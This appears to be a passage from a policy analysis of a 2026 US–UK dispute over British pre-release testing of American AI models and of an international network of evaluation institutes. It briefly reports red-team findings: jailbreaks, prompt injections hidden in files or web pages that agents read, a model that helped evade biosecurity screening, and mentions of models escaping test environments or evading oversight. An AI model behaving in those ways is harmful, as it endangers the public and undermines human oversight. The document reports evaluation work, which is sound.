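"Retain" was tactful, since AISI had already missed Mythos 5.1. The statement doesn't mention the White House request or its withdrawal. It is more reliable than an anonymous briefing, because a minister who misleads Parliament has to correct the record. It is good evidence that AISI had at least one of the newest American models in October, but weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, because the only model Narayan named was Google's.

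### Whether American testers still go first

It is unclear how much the White House gave up. Politico had described a request to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. In October, Reuters described it as a request not to share models with AISI "before release". Under Politico's version, AISI could already have tested a model before release if the US government finished early enough. The White House could therefore have told developers that AISI may see models before release, but after the US government had tested them, and newspapers could have called this a reversal even though it was close to the original policy.

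The Telegraph, as Butcher relays it, described access as "reinstated", which suggests a more generous arrangement. The word would naturally mean the access AISI had before September, when it often worked alongside the Americans or ahead of them.

None of the accounts of the reversal mentions a change to the June executive order and its voluntary early access for the US government. The reason the American official gave in September, that these are American companies, was still true in October.

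Washington most likely withdrew its objection to British testing before release and kept its own early access to new models. Neither government has said publicly whether AISI must wait for the Americans to finish or may start at the same time.

### What may have changed Washington's mind

None of these accounts gives any cause for the reversal other than Narayan's lobbying. The timing fits, since the discussions in New York took place before the reversal, at about the time Politico published its story. But his role may be overstated. The Telegraph also previewed the speech Narayan was to give the next day, so its sources probably included British officials, who had good reason to make the minister look effective. In his own statement, Narayan credited the government as a whole.

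American policy was also changing in those weeks. In late September AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in Washington. Butcher describes it as self-regulation and contrasts it with the common international standards Andy Burnham had called for at the UN. On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force. It is called the Super Intelligence Force and its leader is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). On 9 October, two days before the Telegraph story, the task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

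Reuters interpreted the reversal as a softening of the American stance on international AI safety. It added that Trump's resistance to binding safety requirements appeared to be shifting, citing the reporting rule. This reasonably describes the mood, but it doesn't show that the accord or the task force caused the reversal. Both concerned what American companies should do at home, and a government can tighten its own rules without giving an ally access to models.

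No official quoted in the reports connected the task force to the reversal, and the task force was only a week old. The two could still be related. Incident reports would give Washington another way to learn about dangerous models, which might make testing them first seem less important, and intelligence officials are used to sharing secrets with Britain.

AISI itself removed a possible obstacle on 1 October, when *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that AISI could resume most evaluations. It had paused its riskiest cyber tests after the July accident. The announcement may have reassured American officials, though there is no report that it did. Because of the pause, AISI could not have run those tests on Mythos 5.1 in September anyway, so Britain lost somewhat less when the model was withheld than it seemed to at the time.

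According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, told the Guardian that the leading developers are not secure enough to stop a hostile state from taking their models. If he is right, keeping a model away from AISI would do very little to protect it, because a foreign intelligence service could steal it from the developer.

### Narayan's speech and the bill

Narayan gave the speech on 12 October at Imperial College London. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the published transcript, begins with the factory inspectorate that Britain created in 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The first four inspectors were responsible for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that new laws are not enough and a government also needs institutions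 with the expertise to act, and praised AISI as one of them.

The comparison is awkward for the government because the state of the 1830s lacked people to enforce its laws, whereas AISI has more than 100 technical experts but no legal right of access to new AI models.

Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He also said developers should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). But the measures he announced that day did not include a duty to submit models for testing.

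Most of them concerned Britain's own defences. In two pilot programmes, government experts had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments, and Narayan announced an urgent extension of the work. Officials were also planning how to respond if AI agents caused serious harm, and would explore how British hardware expertise could help outsiders verify developers' claims about their systems. The defensive programme presumably relies on American models too, in which case another ban like the one in June could disrupt it, regardless of which models Washington let AISI test.

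According to Butcher, the Telegraph reported that Narayan would announce amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to tighten the rules on how operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches. But Narayan told Parliament only that the government was "considering" how to strengthen the regime. The possibilities included ways to identify and report near misses, reduce AI risks that spread across organisations, and learn from incidents. The Cabinet Office added that the work would cover loss of control, in which autonomous systems evade human oversight.

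Muncaster (2026) described the legislative part as "tweaks" in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, and Woollacott (2026) asked in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* whether the pledges went far enough. The pledges did not improve AISI's access. All the proposals for the bill deal with incidents and the safety of essential services, so they mostly concern models already in use.

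The AI amendment the government tabled a week later didn't change this. By 24 November the bill was back in the Commons for MPs to consider the Lords' changes, normally one of the last stages before a bill becomes law. Britain has therefore not moved to put AISI's early access into law, and Jonathan Reynolds's opposition in December suggests it won't soon.

### British testing of the autumn's models

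The reversal should show up in what AISI tested afterwards. Developers released three important models or pairs of models between the start of October and mid-November. AISI tested all of them at some point, but it is harder to establish when.

| Model | Release | Evidence of British testing | Tested before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | To selected defenders by 1 October | Narayan's statement of 12 October | Unclear |
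| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | AISI section in the system card | Almost certainly |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | AISI report of 1 December | Unclear |

The model Narayan named, Google's, was already in use outside the company. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported on 1 October that Google was rolling it out to a small group of trusted cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. An AISI evaluation under way on 12 October may therefore have preceded general release, but it did not precede all outside use unless it began before the defenders got the model. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), covers independent outside testing of the model's abilities in cyberattacks, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. AISI may well have done some of that testing, but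 Narayan did not say when its evaluation began.

If AISI started before 1 October, it had the model while the White House request was still in force. That would mean either that the request did not cover Google or that American testers had already finished testing it.

The evidence is much better for Anthropic's models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the two models on 9 November. Two days later, Mowshowitz published *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a long commentary that follows the system card's numbering and lists "UK AISI Testing" as section 6.5.7. AISI could hardly have tested the model, agreed a text with Anthropic and got it into the card within two days, so it must have had the model before the launch. The section is in the card's alignment chapter, near sections on honesty and on escapes from test environments, so AISI was examining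 the model's behaviour, an area where it had found many problems with Mythos 5.

This was a change from two months before, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without British testing. It is the best public evidence that the reversal had a practical effect. It doesn't settle which country's testers went first, since the Americans could have finished with Mythos 5.2 and still left AISI some time to test it before 9 November.

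AISI's study of 23 October included Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic must have given the institute access in the six weeks after the press reported the omission, though not necessarily after 11 October. Even under the September request, Anthropic could have shared the model once the Americans had tested it, so the late access doesn't show that the US-first rule had ended.

GPT-6.2 Astra is a harder case. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) appeared on 1 December, two weeks after the launch. AISI tested both models and GPT-5.6 Sol on a new cyber range, Zero Energy, which simulates a large organisation's network. Its designers did not plant a way in, and the network's design had passed a security review, so a model has to find a real weakness.

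GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now. In April, AISI had concluded only that the best model could attack small, weakly defended networks.

AISI ran these tests with the model's cyber safeguards disabled and cautioned that the results don't reflect the version sold to the public. Ordinary customers can't switch those safeguards off, so OpenAI must have given AISI special access. But AISI's summary doesn't date the tests, so AISI could have run them before 17 November, in the two weeks after it, or both. OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra was clearer, with separate sections on AISI's findings about alignment and monitoring.

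SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes another outside test, which assessed whether the model could help with biological misuse. SecureBio received the model on 26 October, 22 days before the launch, and sent OpenAI preliminary findings after four days. With the separate biological filters disabled, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. SecureBio received new launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November.

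The early start made the repair possible. If American officials had received the model on the same day as SecureBio and used their full 30 days, they would have finished on 25 November, eight days after the launch. They may have started earlier or worked faster. But a British tester who had to wait for them to finish could easily have missed the period in which OpenAI was still changing the safeguards, while a private organisation was already testing the model.

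### The cryptography disclosure of December

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that AI had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies said that each had made its discovery separately while testing unreleased models, and that they had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards built to withstand quantum computers. Both companies will still move to those standards sooner than planned, in the first half of 2027.

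Britain learned of the discovery from the US government. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that the British cyber agency, after a US briefing, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency too saw no immediate threat. Its confirmation suggests that the Americans had shared more than a bare warning, though the agency may have relied partly on their judgement.

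The two governments can therefore still share a very sensitive finding quickly. A defender of US-first review could cite this as an example of Britain benefiting without early access, though Washington decides what to pass on and when.

This does not show whether AISI had kept its access or lost it again. The Americans shared a discovery rather than a model, and they shared it with a cyber agency rather than with AISI. Companies also have good reason to tell their own government first about a flaw in encryption that its most sensitive networks may use, even if foreign testers are already working on the same models. The companies made these discoveries in their own tests and did not disclose whether AISI had the models.

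## What the episode meant for the international network of institutes

AISI and CAISI both belong to a network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union. AISI was coordinating that network in September 2026, so a request aimed at AISI could have hurt the other members too. The request probably did almost no direct damage, because there is no evidence that the network has ever tested an unreleased model.

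### From Seoul to San Diego

The Australian Government says the network's work builds on a statement of intent on cooperation in AI safety science, which governments issued at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The members first met in San Francisco that November, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, with founding the network. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

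In December 2025 the institutes met in San Diego and renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* that the new name reflected a "re-focus" of the group's priorities. The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year.

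Britain became Network Coordinator at the same meeting, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. As coordinator, UK AISI helps shape the network's work and leads the writing of its guidance, but nothing published gives it authority over other members' testing. The institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the role as one for 2026, which leaves open who will coordinate in 2027.

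The United States stayed in the network. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST wrote two months later that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. NIST listed CAISI's aims as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence, so the US government seems to have valued the network mainly as a place to shape technical standards. None of the announcements commits a member to sharing access to models.

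### The joint exercises

The network has published the results of three joint testing exercises.

| Exercise | Participants | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October to November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages |
| Languages, report of June 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, UK | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Harmful requests and jailbreaks in 10 languages |
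| Agents, July 2025 | The same nine | Unnamed | Fraud and data leaks in 9 languages, hacking challenges |

The pilot was a trial run, and its main finding was that two competent institutes can easily get different scores from the same model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that on a set of grade-school word problems, Singapore first measured 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The three institutes shared their code and read the transcripts together. The differences came from how their software extracted the model's answers and how much text they let the model write while reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

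On the reading test, each institute deliberately wrote its own prompts. The American institute gave the model detailed instructions and told it to reason step by step, and got a score of 82.7, more than nine points above the British one. That gap is larger than most gaps between rival models in British and American tests that autumn. A government that receives another's score without the method could therefore easily misread a model.

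*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which Singapore led. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into languages including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Safeguards in the other languages were generally slightly weaker than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaks. In Cantonese, Malay and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions.

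A third model marked the answers, and people fluent in each language checked its marks. Vij and colleagues concluded that human checkers were still needed, especially for subtle harms. They also found that literal translation isn't enough, because a prompt full of English names, for example, is a poor test of a model's safeguards in Telugu. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' early report, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, adds that the members also tested over 130,000 cybersecurity prompts.

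The third exercise moved from chatbots to agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested two models with simulated tools on 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks were criminal requests, and others were innocent but had a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page that the agent would read. The larger model behaved acceptably in about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller in about 23%, whereas some results in the previous exercise had reached 99%.

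These figures make the agents look more dangerous than they were. For some of the innocent tasks, the testers counted agents as failing if they couldn't do the job, and in English roughly 30% of innocent tasks failed in execution. The marks given by models differed from those given by humans in 15 to 41% of cases, depending on model and language, and were usually too lenient.

AISI led a separate strand on hacking. Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open models on Cybench, which the American institute had used in 2024, and on an easier set of 79 tasks. They changed one setting at a time to see what affected the scores. The choice of task set had the largest effect, while rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference. The uncertainty in the scores stopped shrinking after about five attempts at each task, a useful finding for an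 institute with little money.

### Whether any exercise used an unreleased model

The pilot and the language exercise did not. Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 are open models, which anyone can download.

It is slightly less certain that the agent exercise used only released models, because Seah and colleagues identify the models only by letter. The hacking strand used open models. In the fraud and leakage strand, the larger of the two agents was closed, as was one of the models that marked the results. The closed agent was very likely a commercial product. Seah and colleagues chose the agents for variety in size and type of access and for their built-in ability to use tools, none of which requires a pre-release version, and South Korea also ran its own tests on the closed agent.

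A request to hold back unreleased models would therefore not have affected any of the three exercises. The United States had also stopped taking part as a tester by 2025, since neither of that year's reports lists it among the participants, although the hacking strand used CAISI's published software for Cybench. Any harm American policy did to the network's joint testing came a year before the September request.

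The guidance from the network (NAAIMES) had just as little to do with the dispute. In July 2026 its members met in Seoul and completed their first best practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for outside evaluators who run existing tests that a computer can mark. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how likely a model is to misbehave, and uplift studies, which make up most of what AISI does with an unreleased model.

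### What the other members could have lost indirectly

The request could still have hurt the other members if they relied on British findings about unreleased models. AISI's job includes reporting to allied governments, so it probably briefs some members before a launch. How much it tells them is unknown.

The network has no published arrangement for passing on confidential results. In February 2026 its members listed what evaluators should share among their unsettled questions. The Canadian institute later proposed an answer in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post published by Canada's industry department (ISED). The post favours openness about aims and methods. According to the summary in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it also says evaluators should withhold sensitive details such as test questions about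 weapons and insights from jailbreaks.

That is sensible advice for publication, but it means that institutes that trust each other have to share privately the details another government would most want before a launch. A US-first rule would delay this sharing, because AISI would get the model later and its partners would hear from AISI later still. Any partner that relied on AISI's published figure for Mythos 5.1 had to wait until 23 October, when the public got it too.

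The network could also lose expertise. In the 2025 hacking tests, doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), barely improved its success. Seah and colleagues concluded that returns had begun to diminish before 1 million tokens. AISI found the opposite with newer agents in 2026, so an institute that based its token limits on the 2025 results could badly underestimate a new model's abilities.

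The network plans to write guidance on agents next, and AISI's experience with the strongest ones is an obvious source. A long ban would have made that experience somewhat less current. But AISI could still have tested the models after release, so the guidance would have fallen behind by weeks rather than years.

### What other governments had, and what they said

AISI and the American agencies are the only government testers whose early access is well documented. According to Stan, Bloomberg called AISI the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. There is no public evidence that the institutes of Japan, Singapore, Canada, France or South Korea, or the EU AI Office, tested an unreleased American frontier model in 2026, though some of them may have private arrangements.

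No other government is on record as reacting to the September request or its reversal in October. Canadian and European politicians had reacted sharply to the June export ban, but that ban took working tools away from users in their own countries. The September request affected only one British institute's early access, so governments without such access had nothing to lose and little reason to quarrel with Washington.

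The network also has no known statement about the request, and its latest known meeting and publication both date from July 2026. Little can be concluded from this, because members tend to meet alongside large research conferences in July and December, so a quiet autumn is normal. AISI was also badly placed to use its role as coordinator to complain about another member while the British government was trying to keep the dispute private.

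### A brief dispute between two allies

One can read the episode as a brief bilateral quarrel. The reversal came within three weeks of the first reports, and Mythos 5.1 is the only model AISI is known to have missed. The network's exercises didn't depend on the access in dispute, and no third country complained.

This is a fair account of the damage so far, but a less convincing account of the policy. The official's reason for the policy, that the developers are American, would apply equally to Japan or France. If Britain was the only country affected, that may be because the others had little access to lose.

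It is unclear whether AISI still has to wait for the Americans to finish. If it does, the dispute ended without settling the issue that caused it.

### Access by Washington's consent

The summer's events support the less comfortable view that foreign governments see new American models only when Washington allows it. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described power over access as shifting from the technology companies to the government. The White House disputed this, and Constantin was writing about companies that wanted to use the models, not about foreign testers. Still, the September request extended the same kind of influence to testers' access.

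The way the dispute ended is stronger evidence than the request itself, because AISI's agreements with the developers and its record of finding faults for them did not settle it, and Narayan also had to negotiate with the American government.

The evidence is still not conclusive, because the July accident had given Anthropic its own reason to postpone British tests, and AISI did get GPT-6 Astra before its release. The evidence shows that an American objection can interrupt access, but American approval doesn't guarantee it, since a developer can still decline to take part and AISI would have no remedy.

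The dependence also has limits. Washington can't hold back an open model that is already online, and it has no comparable influence over French or Chinese developers. But the models that worry governments most are closed American ones, so these exceptions reduce the dependence less than their number suggests.

### Laws, domestic models and pooled tests

If access depends on Washington, other countries have a reason to look for alternatives. There is no evidence that the September request has led any of them to look, so the case for each alternative must rest on how well it would work.

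A legal duty to submit models would help if a company were reluctant, but much less if the American government were, because a developer given conflicting instructions could leave a foreign market more easily than the United States. The EU has the large market and general AI law that such a duty would need. Its code of practice already sets standards for model evaluations, which NAAIMES notes must be valid and reproducible, but standards for test quality don't give the EU AI Office access to unreleased models.

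Developing a model at home would protect a country's customers from another ban like the one in June. France has a developer in Mistral, whose model the network used in 2025. But the French government couldn't learn what the next Mythos can do from a French model, and attackers abroad won't use only French software.

Pooled testing fits the network best, and it could work much as the network's language exercise did. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages while the other members translated the prompts and checked the answers. In the same way, a single institute could hold an unreleased model while the others contributed tasks, language skills and experts. This would partly address the American worry about leaks, because few more people would have access to the model.

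The members would have to agree on their methods in advance. In the pilot, three institutes met every week in October and November 2024 and still had to track down the cause of a difference in their results on grade-school mathematics. A pre-release test may last only one or two weeks, which is too short for that. The 2026 guidance makes a start by advising evaluators always to use the same marking criteria, but to adapt prompts to each model when testing the most it can do.

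Pooling might make American consent easier to get, though it would not remove the need for it. Nine governments asking together are harder to ignore than Britain alone, and they could offer something in return, such as tests in languages that CAISI doesn't cover. But Washington might be less willing to share details of a model's weaknesses with nine governments than with one close intelligence ally.

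### Britain's G20 presidency

According to Butcher, Andy Burnham pledged at the UN in September to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a broader forum than the network, to pursue common international safety standards. Butcher's account of the pledge doesn't mention testing or access to models.

The G20 includes eight of the network's ten members, all except Singapore and Kenya. It also includes China, so Britain could involve the government of the country with the strongest developers outside the United States. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States can block whatever it refused at the UN. The G20 has a reasonable chance of agreeing on how to measure what models can do, since CAISI already promotes international approaches to measurement. The United States would have to change its position much more than it reportedly did in October to agree that foreign governments may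 test American models before release.
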